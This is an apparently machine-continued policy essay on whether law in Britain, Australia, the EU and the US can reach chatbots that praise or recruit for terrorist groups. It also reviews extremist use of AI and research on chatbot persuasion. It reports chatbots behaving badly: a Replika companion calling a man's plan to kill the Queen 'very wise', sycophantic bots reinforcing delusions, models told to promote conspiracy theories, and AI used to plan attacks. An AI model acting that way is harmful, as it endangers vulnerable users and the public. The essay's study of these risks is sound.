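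Ministers could use their power to redefine terms and ask whether a reply would be an offence if a person had published it to the public. That would treat the chatbot roughly as the law treats a human speaker, and it would cover a bot that held up past bombers as a model for young people now. The commander, who does not suggest repeating the attack, would still fall outside the emulation test, though a provider might have to consider section 12(1A). A company could challenge such a regulation by arguing that ministers may act only against illegal content and had used a definition to reach lawful content. Ministers could reply that Parliament expressly let them redefine terms. A rule against praise itself would be harder to defend as a use of this power, and Parliament would do better to pass it as an Act.

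They could also rely on the second purpose and require providers to design their services so that people are less likely to use them for terrorism offences. A provider might then have to consider a persona that spends months drawing an isolated user towards a violent group, even if no single reply was illegal. But there would have to be a plausible connection with a later offence, and a few sentences of praise may not be enough to show one.

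One objection to the power is its breadth. In a March 2026 note, Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, pointed out that each House would decide on the regulations in a single vote and could not amend them, so members who supported most of a set of regulations would have to accept or reject all of it. He also wondered whether members would have enough independent information, since Ofcom seemed to see its role as implementing rules and might not comment publicly on their merits. Given the pace of technological change, he did not argue that the power was necessarily wrong. He suggested that Parliament should prevent ministers from using it to create new offences, but the enacted section does not include that limit. The section expressly protects only the definition of harm from amendment.

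In their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Home Office and two other departments defended the power as "appropriately constrained and predictable" because the new duties would resemble existing ones. They also wanted to avoid waiting for another bill while the technology changed. The first argument is reasonable for duties about abuse images but less reassuring for terrorism content, where copying the existing duties leaves the main question unanswered and changing the definition would be a substantial decision about speech. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons objects that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate legislation he already considers too prescriptive.

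### The December consultation

The government's consultation on using the power runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027. In March the departments had written that they would make regulations if the evidence supported it. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that by December the question was how to close the gap rather than whether to. Ministers propose a new category of AI services that Ofcom would supervise. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport intends to lay regulations in Parliament in 2027. The 2026 Act requires ministers to report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations by then.

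The proposals cover chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists code generators and mentions targeted exemptions. Providers would have to assess the risk that their services generate illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine a company that failed to do so up to £18 million, or up to 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue if that revenue exceeded £180 million.

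The department's announcement does not explain how a provider should decide whether a private reply praising a bombing is illegal. The department asks which services the law should cover and what they should have to do, and gives sexual images and encouragement of suicide as examples. Reuters lists terrorist content among the risks the government wants to address, so ministers evidently expect the duties to apply to some of it. If they simply apply the present duties to standalone chatbots, a companion app would be in the same uncertain position as the character site.

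Some critics think a duty confined to illegal content is too narrow. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) warns that chatbots can generate dangerous but legal material. The law firm considers this a serious gap for children and points to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which lets ministers require services to restrict children's access to the whole service or to particular features, for example through time limits or curfews.

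Such restrictions may suit the fifteen-year-old's case better than a wider definition of terrorism content. The government also plans to require breaks in use for people under 18, The News International reports. A break would interrupt his nightly conversations with the commander without anyone having to judge whether a sentence was unlawful. The historian could still ask questions. But the rule would not help a lonely man of nineteen, and it would also interrupt a teenager practising French.

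### Private conversations and companies abroad

Ministers acknowledge that harm from chatbots is hard to find because a chatbot talks to one person in private, often for hours. People who see a post on a social network can complain about it, but the only person who sees the commander's praise may be the boy who enjoys it.

A regulator can learn a lot without reading users' conversations. Ofcom could demand a company's risk assessments and test results, or have its staff open accounts and talk to extremist personas, as Hall did. Tests would show whether a service readily generates praise for terrorists, but they would show less about whether a bot becomes more extreme over months of conversation with the same person.

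Scanning private conversations would find more, but it would intrude much further on privacy. Under the existing Act, Ofcom can in some circumstances require a service to use approved technology to detect terrorism content in public communications, and child abuse material in both public and private ones. Section 216A lets ministers create similar powers for AI services, so ministers will have to decide whether a conversation with a chatbot deserves the same protection as a private message. The case for scanning is weaker for praise of terrorism than for child abuse images, because a filter for praise would also collect the conversations of historians and novelists.

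A further difficulty is enforcing the rules against providers abroad. The regulations can cover a foreign service if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that it presents a material risk of significant harm to them. A large American company with British customers has reasons to comply, but an anonymous developer who offers an uncensored chatbot from another country may ignore Ofcom's letters. According to Hall's note, a rule changes nothing unless the service complies, or Ofcom notices that it has not and is willing to investigate, all of which takes time. The power also applies only to internet services, so it would not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs the commander at home.

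Evidence from the Act so far is mixed. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had begun sending it quarterly reports on how the platform handles suspected hate and terror content that users report, so the regulator can obtain regular information from a large foreign company. But Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told witnesses that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them began (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Nine months is a short time, and the finding concerns children's online experience generally, but it is still a reason to doubt that a new duty would quickly change what chatbots tell teenagers.

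### Australia's rule on pro-terror material

Australia has avoided much of the British difficulty because its definition of the material does not require an offence. In December 2024, an industry standard made by the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, took effect for a broad group of websites and apps. It covers generative AI services that present a material risk of producing the most serious kinds of content, and platforms that distribute AI models. Providers must take steps against "pro-terror material", among other things. A separate code, in force since March 2024, covers AI features in search engines.

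The definition of pro-terror material follows Australian classification law. It covers material that urges or instructs people to commit a terrorist act, and praise that risks leading someone to commit one. A provider can apply this test to a chatbot's reply without identifying a speaker, inferring a state of mind or showing that the reply had a public audience. A company that breaches the standard risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

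The commander's praise would not automatically qualify. If the bombing is decades old and the organisation has disbanded, the risk that a reader will copy it may be negligible. The risk is greater if the group is still active and the bot is speaking to an admirer. The provider must therefore predict how readers will react, which is difficult when it knows little about them. But it is assessing danger, whereas a British provider may have to consider what an imaginary person controlling the bot was thinking.

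The Australian approach restricts free expression, because a company may have to stop its chatbot from producing text that a person could write without committing a crime. Australian officials already apply a similar test to books and films, but they judge finished works. A chatbot provider has to build that judgment into a system that answers in seconds.

### European rules for platforms and models

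None of the three European Union laws that might seem to apply is a general rule against private praise of terrorism. Regulation (EU) 2021/784, on terrorist content online, lets national authorities order a hosting service to remove such content within one hour. Its definition includes glorification that advocates terrorist offences and creates a danger that someone will commit one. The regulation covers content that a service stores at a user's request and makes available to the public. An authority could use it against the commander's posts on a public feed, or against a persona description that advocated attacks, but not against the private reply.

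The Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, also requires hosting services to deal with illegal content. It takes the meaning of "illegal" from other European and national laws, so the duty has the same circularity as the British one. Even the broad French offence of *apologie* requires a public statement. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the design of their services, including risks to public security and to children. These risks can arise from lawful content, so a very large social network that built extremist characters into its app might have to address them, while a small companion site would not.

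The AI Act of 2024 applies to AI systems whether or not anyone publishes their output. It prohibits systems that distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, either by using purposefully manipulative techniques or by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social situation. A chatbot built to radicalise lonely teenagers could fall under this ban even if its maker committed no terrorism offence. The commander, who gives an opinion when asked and seeks nothing from the user, probably would not. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but that duty concerns large-scale harm, so an occasional sentence about an old bombing is unlikely to trigger it.

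### Lawsuits in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the duties Ofcom enforces for chatbots that praise terrorism, and the First Amendment would make such duties difficult to impose. Pressure on providers comes largely from lawsuits filed after someone has died or been injured. These suits, such as Megan Garcia's, usually allege that the chatbot was a defective product, that the company designed it negligently, or that the company failed to warn users of a danger.

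Some of these suits concern violence against other people. In December 2024 two Texas families sued Character Technologies and Google. One family alleged that when a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot told him it could understand why children kill their parents. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusion that she was plotting against him.

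Like the case of the fifteen-year-old, the Adams claim is about a chatbot that kept agreeing with a vulnerable person, but it involves a delusion about a particular victim. Someone injured in a terrorist attack would have to show that months of praise for earlier bombings had helped cause the attack, and that the company should have foreseen it. A young man who already admired the group and read its propaganda elsewhere might have attacked anyway.

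Earlier suits over extremist content on social media suggest how hard this would be. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub argued that social media companies had aided the group by hosting and recommending its material. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. In July 2025 a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss product-liability claims that blamed social media platforms for radicalising the man who murdered ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket. It held that the First Amendment and section 230 both protected the platforms. Section 230 is a federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what other people post.

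A chatbot provider has a weaker claim to section 230 immunity because its own model composes the reply. It would still have a First Amendment defence, which would be stronger for an opinion about a past bombing than for advice to kill a parent. A plaintiff might do better to challenge features unrelated to the opinion, such as a design that keeps a teenager talking all night or a failure to respond when he says he wants to hurt people. Even a successful claim would come after the injury, and would give the company little reason to stop its chatbot from calling the bombing heroic to other users.

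## How endorsing a terrorist group differs from recruiting for it

People who think a chatbot's praise for terrorists should be legal usually accept a ban on chatbots recruiting for them. That compromise works only if companies and courts can distinguish praise from recruitment. Hall's al-Adna bot did both in one conversation, and a user who reads every night that a group's bombers were heroes may feel invited to join even if the bot never asks.

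### Recruitment in law

Article 6 of the EU's Directive 2017/541 requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally solicits another person to commit a terrorist offence, to contribute to one, or to take part in a terrorist group's criminal activities. This applies even if no attack follows. Article 5, which covers glorification, applies only to messages to the public, while Article 6 also covers private requests. A man who tells one friend over dinner that a bombing was heroic falls outside both articles, but if he asks the friend to help with the next bombing, that is recruitment under Article 6.

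The nearest British offence to recruitment is inviting support for a proscribed organisation, under section 12(1) of the Terrorism Act 2000. The courts have read it to cover a request for approval as well as a request to fight, which makes it wider than recruitment in one respect. In Anjem Choudary's case, the prosecution relied partly on an oath of allegiance to Islamic State that had appeared online with his name on it. The offence is also narrower than recruitment, because it doesn't cover asking someone to join a group the government has not proscribed, or to attack alone. In those cases, a prosecutor would need the general law on encouraging crime.

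The American material support statute bars anyone from providing certain things, including "personnel", to a designated foreign terrorist organisation. A person provides personnel by knowingly supplying the group with one or more people, possibly including himself, to work under its direction or control or to help run it. Trying to do so is also a crime.

All three laws require a human recruiter, so the joining variant, in which the commander invites the user into the organisation, raises the difficulty that Hall described, because no person has done the recruiting. The user could still be prosecuted. American courts have convicted people who tried to join a group through an undercover FBI agent posing as one of its contacts. By the same reasoning, a user who believed the commander and set off to join the real organisation could be guilty of attempting to provide himself as personnel. The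 law might then punish only the user, even though the bot had misled him.

### What a recruiter does

The legal definitions contain little about how recruitment works in practice. The table compares a human recruiter with the commander and the joining variant on five features.

| Feature | Human recruiter | Commander bot | Joining variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to a particular person | Picks someone out and asks him to join or help | None; it gives an opinion when the user asks for one | Present, though the user found the bot |
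| A link to a real group | Acts for the group or can reach people who do | None; the bot only speaks as if it belonged | None, for the same reason |
| Screening | Checks that the recruit is reliable and is not an informer | None | Can ask questions, but nobody checks the answers |
| A next step or contact | Arranges a call, a meeting or an introduction | None | Can name somewhere to go, real or invented |
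| Practical capacity | Can obtain training, money, travel or weapons | None | Can promise all of these but supply only information |

The part of recruiting that a character bot imitates best is the request to join. It can use what a user has told it about his loneliness or anger, and it can repeat the invitation every evening. But it does not normally choose whom to recruit. Allen points out that, until extremist personas are numerous and can seek people out, a recruit would have to go to the bot himself and keep following its lead.

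A bot can also point users toward a group without having any link to it. The Julius Evola persona that Allen tried recommended a real neo-Nazi network, although he had no evidence that an extremist had made the persona. A user who took the advice might meet actual members, who could then recruit him. Or the advice might be useless, because a language model can produce a convincing name for a channel that does not exist. The wording would look much the same in either case, so a company would have to check whether the contact was real to judge how dangerous the invitation was.

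Screening is the part of recruitment that most clearly depends on people. Islamic State's entry forms, which leaked in 2016, asked foreign recruits who had recommended them. A bot can ask the same question, but it can't judge whether the referee is trustworthy. A cautious group also has good reason to suspect anyone who arrives from a commercial website that may keep a record of their messages.

The time it takes to check recruits limits how much a group would gain from automating its outreach. Suppose a bot talks to 100,000 people and 100 of them ask to join. If a human recruiter needs ten hours to check each one, the group has 1,000 hours of work, or about six months for one person working full time. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how automating conversations would leave more people waiting to be checked.

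A group could connect a chatbot to its own members, so that the bot found sympathisers and a member then took over. That arrangement would have all five features. The police could also arrest the people running it, since they would be recruiting through a chatbot much as others have recruited through a website.

### Where the line blurs

A reader can usually tell whether a single reply contains a request, but it is harder to tell whether a whole conversation does. A human recruiter may praise first and ask much later, or wait for the recruit to offer. Suppose a user tells the commander chatbot that he wishes he could do something as brave as the bombers did, and it warmly replies that he has the same courage. Neither message asks him to join, but a reasonable reader might read the two together as an invitation. Because chatbots tend to agree with their users, most of that invitation may well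 come from the user himself.

Supporters of a wider rule can argue from this that a ban on recruitment alone would be easy to evade. Opponents can answer that courts already use context to decide whether someone has made an implied request. The opponents seem right that endorsement can still be distinguished from recruitment, but doing so requires judging the whole exchange. A safeguard that checked the commander's replies one at a time would miss the implied invitation.

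A second difficulty is that many terrorists never join a group. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, recalls the "virtual planners" who used social media from conflict zones to persuade strangers elsewhere to attack. Dass does not think AI has replaced these people, but says that lone attackers have to some extent turned to ChatGPT and similar systems for that kind of support. A 2024 article published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, concluded that keeping AI away from known terrorists cannot prevent such exchanges, because they can happen without any known terrorist taking part.

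A lone attacker needs no screening or introduction, so it matters much less that a chatbot cannot supply them. A chatbot can supply the other parts of recruitment, which are a request to act and practical help. This is a strong reason to worry about the planning variant and about a bot that urges its user to attack. It is a weaker reason to worry about the commander, which neither asks for an attack nor helps with one, unless praise alone can move a person towards violence.

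### What extremists have done with AI

There is good evidence that terrorist groups and their supporters use generative AI, but most of it concerns propaganda and planning. Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky compared the use of generative AI by Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and networks that pursue violence for its own sake. They describe some of their findings in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), published by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism.

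The jihadist images in the study largely avoided gore, which can trigger moderation systems, and human faces, which Salafi teaching forbids artists to depict. Supporters preferred lions, horses and masked fighters, and usually added religious chants or other elements so followers would understand the reference. Some used interior-design tools to generate images of luxurious rooms with a television showing a propaganda video. Others hid a leader's face in a landscape for viewers to find.

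Supporters of the extreme right used AI to make joke pictures of the Christchurch attacker riding a child's pink bicycle, and of other killers dancing or watching sport, often with the number of people they had murdered printed across the image. VOX-Pol reports that some of these pictures drew many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok. The pictures endorse the killers but contain no call to action, and a keyword filter would struggle to recognise the endorsement. *Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech*, a content analysis of 12 violent and non-violent groups in four English-speaking countries, also found the extreme right exploring AI, in part to keep ahead of official efforts to prevent extremism.

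Islamic State issued a guide to using generative AI securely in 2023, according to ADF Magazine (2026), and one of its media outlets, Voice of Khorasan, published further guidance in 2025. *Technology Evolves the Tactics* (Stevenson, 2025) describes news bulletins with AI-generated presenters and a March 2025 video in which a digital avatar gave bomb-making instructions. In a June 2026 analysis that DW describes, two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, noted Telegram channels devoted to AI and saw extremists sharing links to their chatbot conversations and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

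The most detailed account of AI use inside a terrorist organisation comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she found that both main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and post-mission reviews. One former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026)). He had already joined and was describing a tool that helped him fight, which has little to do with how a chatbot might recruit a new member.

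A chatbot that endorses a terrorist group is different from one that the group runs to recruit, and in December 2025 Allen found little evidence that any recruiting chatbots existed. None of the nearest documented examples quite fits. Al-Adna issued an invitation, but its maker was probably joking. The far-right social network Gab has built chatbots, including Arya, that produced conspiracy theories and antisemitic tirades, but Gab is a company, not a terrorist group. Stevenson recounts that in December 2022 a user of an Islamic State chat server boasted that ChatGPT had given him steps for establishing the caliphate and was "smarter than most activists", but he was already a committed supporter and nobody was using the chatbot to recruit him.

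Evidence on outreach more generally is also limited. GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, reports little sign that generative AI has produced a surge of terrorist material online or helped groups target new kinds of people. A few private approaches may still have succeeded, but researchers would find these hard to detect.

Several plausible uses remain hypothetical. Millar (2026) suggests that extremists could buy commercial data to identify people who seem isolated, short of money or eager to belong, and then send them recruitment material suited to their mood. If a group connected such a system to a chatbot, the bot could contact people first. Allen notes that fraudsters and hackers have already built their own chatbots, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, and a man in Massachusetts made bots that impersonated a woman he was stalking and gave strangers her address. A capable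 group could therefore probably build a recruiting persona now. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, adds that cybercriminals make the most sophisticated harmful uses of AI and that the distinction between them and extremists is weakening.

Broekaert and Clarke recall that extremists built recruitment pipelines on social media and chat applications before the companies had moderation teams to stop them, but they also warn against assuming that each new technology will bring mass radicalisation. The social media precedent gives less reason for alarm about character bots, because those pipelines put sympathisers in touch with real members.

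### Which output deserves attention first

Some terrorism researchers would have developers and regulators use their limited time to stop chatbots from giving operational help. Few say outright that worrying about praise is a distraction, but the case for that view is easy to make. Investigators can connect planning assistance to actual plots. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and it focuses on operational use because propaganda use was already well known. Praise for terrorists is also easy to find elsewhere, so a chatbot adds little by generating more. And refusing to help plan a bombing deprives historians and novelists of much less than refusing to voice a bomber's opinions.

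Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes to DW that a determined person can find most information without AI, but he thinks a patient "bomb-making coach" is far more worrying than a manual. He also expects chatbots to become a significant part of youth radicalisation, so his comments don't support the view that developers can ignore what chatbots say beyond practical instructions.

In the second part of their article, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue that current checks miss too much. Many look for obvious names and slogans, or for a narrow set of harms such as weapons, attack planning, direct incitement and explicit propaganda. Much AI-generated extremist content falls below those thresholds. VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026) reports the full report's conclusion that one-size-fits-all evaluations "will miss the mark". Czerwinsky and Macdonald want developers to test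 separately for the language, symbols and habits of each kind of extremist, with help from specialists, and to publish the results. They also want AI companies and social media platforms to share warnings, so that a meme moderators find on TikTok could inform the checks on the tool that made it.

Separate tests matter because an average can hide how often a model helps one group's supporters. Suppose a model declines 95 of 100 requests for jihadist propaganda but only 55 of 100 requests for far-right memes. Its overall score is 75 per cent, even though far-right supporters get what they want almost half the time.

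The argument about thresholds also applies to the commander, because a check designed to find weapons, plans and calls to violence would pass his reply, which contains none of them. But Macdonald and Czerwinsky describe images that people made and circulated to an audience. Those images show that extremists can use AI to spread praise without triggering such a check. They are not evidence that a private reply calling an old bombing heroic does any harm, so a developer could accept everything Macdonald and Czerwinsky argue about memes and still allow the commander's reply.

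Researchers are starting to develop tests specifically for conversation. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice announce a benchmark for how chatbots handle discussions of violent extremism. The February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which prompted their concern, involved alleged planning. OpenAI did not warn the local police about the attacker, although its safety team had recommended doing so.

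Counting plots is not a fair way to compare the two kinds of output, because the count includes only people who got as far as preparing an attack. A conversation in which a bot merely praised a group would rarely lead to a charge, so it would not be counted, whatever its effect. Even so, operational help is the better choice for a tester who can examine only one kind, since it can lead to injury in few steps and blocking it takes little away from legitimate users.

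The variant that invites users to join a group should probably come next, ahead of the commander. No known group is behind such a bot, but an invitation that names a real organisation could lead a user to people with the means to act, which the bot lacks. A developer can also test for these invitations without deciding which opinions about past bombings are acceptable. The developer would have to hold long conversations with extremist personas, record whether they ask the user to join or support a group, and check whether any contact they offer exists.

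## Whether generated praise moves people towards violence

No one has shown that generated praise makes readers more likely to attack someone. If it did, there would be a strong reason to stop the commander from calling an old bombing heroic, even though it doesn't ask the user to do anything. The evidence consists of one famous criminal case, experiments on other kinds of belief, and a growing number of attackers who used chatbots for practical help.

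### Chail and his companion bot

On 25 December 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. On 5 October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital. Chail had pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, carrying an offensive weapon and making threats to kill, none of which is a terrorism offence.

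Twenty-three days before his arrest, Chail joined Replika, an app for creating a companion to talk to, and made a girlfriend called Sarai. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. He asked whether Sarai still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin, and it replied, "Absolutely I do." When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) recounts that on 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

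Other replies discouraged Chail. On 11 December he wrote that he would probably die once he had achieved his purpose. Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Chail later told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted this explanation. The same chatbot may therefore have strengthened Chail's resolve and later helped to end the attempt.

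The judge found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, months before he joined Replika and before he became psychotic. The judge did not find that Sarai had caused the crime. Chail had applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November. By late December he had lost touch with reality and believed he was communicating through the chatbot with an angel, whom he would join after death.

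Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the chatbot might have influenced Chail. One said that his loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts would have made him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. The other, who did not think Chail was psychotic, said its supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions.

Some later accounts give Sarai a larger role. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes a prolonged relationship in which Chail's fantasy grew into a belief that killing the Queen was moral. This does not fit the dates well, because Chail had owned the crossbow for three weeks before he met Sarai. In December 2025 Allen called Chail's the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone to radicalise himself towards violence, though he noted similar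 indications in a French case then before the courts. The judge's findings suggest that Sarai more likely affected Chail's determination and timing than his ideas.

The case is also poor evidence about the commander because Sarai was a virtual girlfriend, not an extremist persona, and nothing in the judge's remarks suggests that it praised a terrorist group or a past attack. It approved of a plan that Chail had described to it, which is much closer to urging violence than praising a bombing that other people carried out years ago.

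### How an agreeable chatbot might radicalise someone

Even so, many researchers think that Chail's conversations show how a chatbot could draw someone towards violence. Dukić and colleagues set out most of the proposed mechanism. Applied to the lonely fifteen-year-old who already admires the commander's organisation, it has five steps:

1. The boy talks to the bot every evening. It is always available and never loses patience, and nobody else sees the conversation.
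2. He describes a grievance, or his admiration for the bombers, and the bot agrees with him. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please its user by going along with his views.
3. No friend, parent or teacher is there to disagree, so he keeps reading his own opinion in more fluent words.
4. He becomes more certain, starts to see the cause as part of who he is, and comes to think that violence is justified.
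5. He acts on that belief.

The second step has the best evidence. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT was ten times more likely to respond affirmatively than critically, though this is partly because much of what people tell a chatbot is true or harmless. OpenAI withdrew one version of its GPT-4o model over concerns that it was so agreeable that it reinforced harmful beliefs, which is a better sign of a fault. In the institute's own tests, which used hateful and conspiratorial prompts, the average risk score of mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 to 2.1 out of five over a conversation. The rise is modest, and the scores describe the bots' replies, not their effect on a reader.

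Sarai was only partly sycophantic, since it also told Chail to live. Valentina Pitardi, who has studied Replika's effects on its users, told the BBC that AI friends always agree with the people who talk to them, which was an exaggeration even in the best-known case.

There is much less evidence on the third step. Earlier research by the institute found that one-to-one conversations matter more to radicalisation than broad exposure to violent extremist content, but that work predates modern chatbots. A direct test would compare people who have the same conversation alone and with others present. The loop may also be less closed than its name suggests, because a boy who talks to the commander at night usually still sees other people at school.

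Experiments have measured whether a conversation makes people more certain of something, which is part of the fourth step, but they have not tested the fifth. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how such conversations relate to real-world action.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested written propaganda in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), a survey experiment with 8,221 American adults. Some read articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns, and others read articles on the same themes by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. About 24 per cent of people who had read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original articles and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions.

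Conversation seems to persuade people more than reading does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, found that a chat with a leading model moved political opinions roughly 40 to 50 per cent further than a short written message. It also found that chatbots that made more factual claims in a conversation tended to be more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual added comparatively little.

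The experiments closest to extremism concern conspiracy theories, which often connect a private grievance to an extremist ideology. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its likelihood from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it, and rated it again.

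In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards. Average belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. In the second experiment, 814 people used the ordinary GPT-4o, which had similar effects in both directions. In the third, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and it raised belief by less than five points but still lowered it by eleven.

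The fourth experiment tested newer models on 1,272 people. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when they argued for it. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

A chatbot can therefore make a false and hostile idea more believable within minutes, if someone instructs it to. The commander, by contrast, only answers a question. The bots in the first three experiments also made about a dozen checkable factual claims per conversation, whereas the statement that a bombing was heroic contains none. If chatbots persuade people mainly through factual claims, praise alone should persuade few people.

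But a lonely boy might also adopt the commander's opinion because he wants the approval of someone he looks up to, and none of these experiments tested that. Instructing the chatbot to be accurate would not prevent the praise, since the bombing really happened and "heroic" is a judgement.

The experiments offer mixed evidence on whether people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In the first two, participants found the bot less adversarial when it promoted the theory. But across all the conversations in which the bots followed their instructions, people rated the bots that argued against the theory slightly better overall.

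The participants were also undecided adults, while the boy is a minor who already admires the group. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, chatbots seemed to convince people with moderate views most easily, and some people with more extreme views held them more firmly when the bot disagreed. These findings are exploratory. If they hold, the commander's praise might not change the boy's mind much, but a bot that lectured him could make him more stubborn.

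Costello and colleagues also found that the damage was reversible. In the first experiment, a second conversation correcting the bot's false claims reduced belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. This is less reassuring for someone who discusses these ideas only with a chatbot, because nobody else knows that he needs correcting.

### From opinion to violence

Even a small public act seems to require more than a change of opinion. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Claude and Grok had raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share of people willing to post in the theory's favour rose by only about nine percentage points, and that rise could have been due to chance. Conversations in which a chatbot argued against the theories had a much larger effect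 on what people would post.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) measured support for violence directly. Its participants were 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 who held them about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to a chatbot that argued against these theories reduced belief in them by about seven points on a 100-point scale, compared with talking about something unrelated. It had no effect on support for political violence in the Kirk experiment. Support was already so low that it could hardly have fallen, so the result does not show whether a chatbot could raise it.

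*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) found a rise in support for violent protest among AI agents that other agents tried to persuade. Support fell at first, whether or not the agents faced persuasion. After about ten turns, those facing it supported violent protest slightly more than those that weren't. This is weak evidence about humans, because language models tend to go along with whoever is addressing them.

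The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko treat radical opinion and radical action as separate, with different causes. Most people who think political violence is justified never commit any, and some people who do commit it have no strong opinions and join in for friends, excitement or status. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 people who admire a terrorist group eventually attempts an attack, and that chatbots increase the number of admirers from 100,000 to 110,000. If the new admirers are as dangerous as the old ones, there will be one more attacker. People whom a chatbot has mildly impressed are probably less dangerous. Even a small effect would matter, though, because one attacker could kill many people.

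### Attackers who used chatbots

Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms find terrorist content, tracks attacks and plots involving AI. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, the tracker contained more than 30 public cases by July 2026, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases include mass violence as well as terrorism. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, a Czech news report, gave the same totals in November.

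Like ICCT's count of plots, the tracker covers operational help, not praise. It would include someone who had decided on violence years before he first used a chatbot. The death toll doesn't show how many people would have survived without AI. GNET reviewed a much smaller set of public cases and concluded that none appeared to involve capabilities the perpetrators would have struggled to get elsewhere.

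In one Australian case, the extremist ideas came before the chatbot. A Sydney boy who had just turned 14 used AI to plan a terrorist attack in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* (2026). He told the court that he had first seen extremist content on TikTok. Police in Montreal arrested another teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI. ICCT notes that the details have not been disclosed, so it is too early to tell what part a chatbot played.

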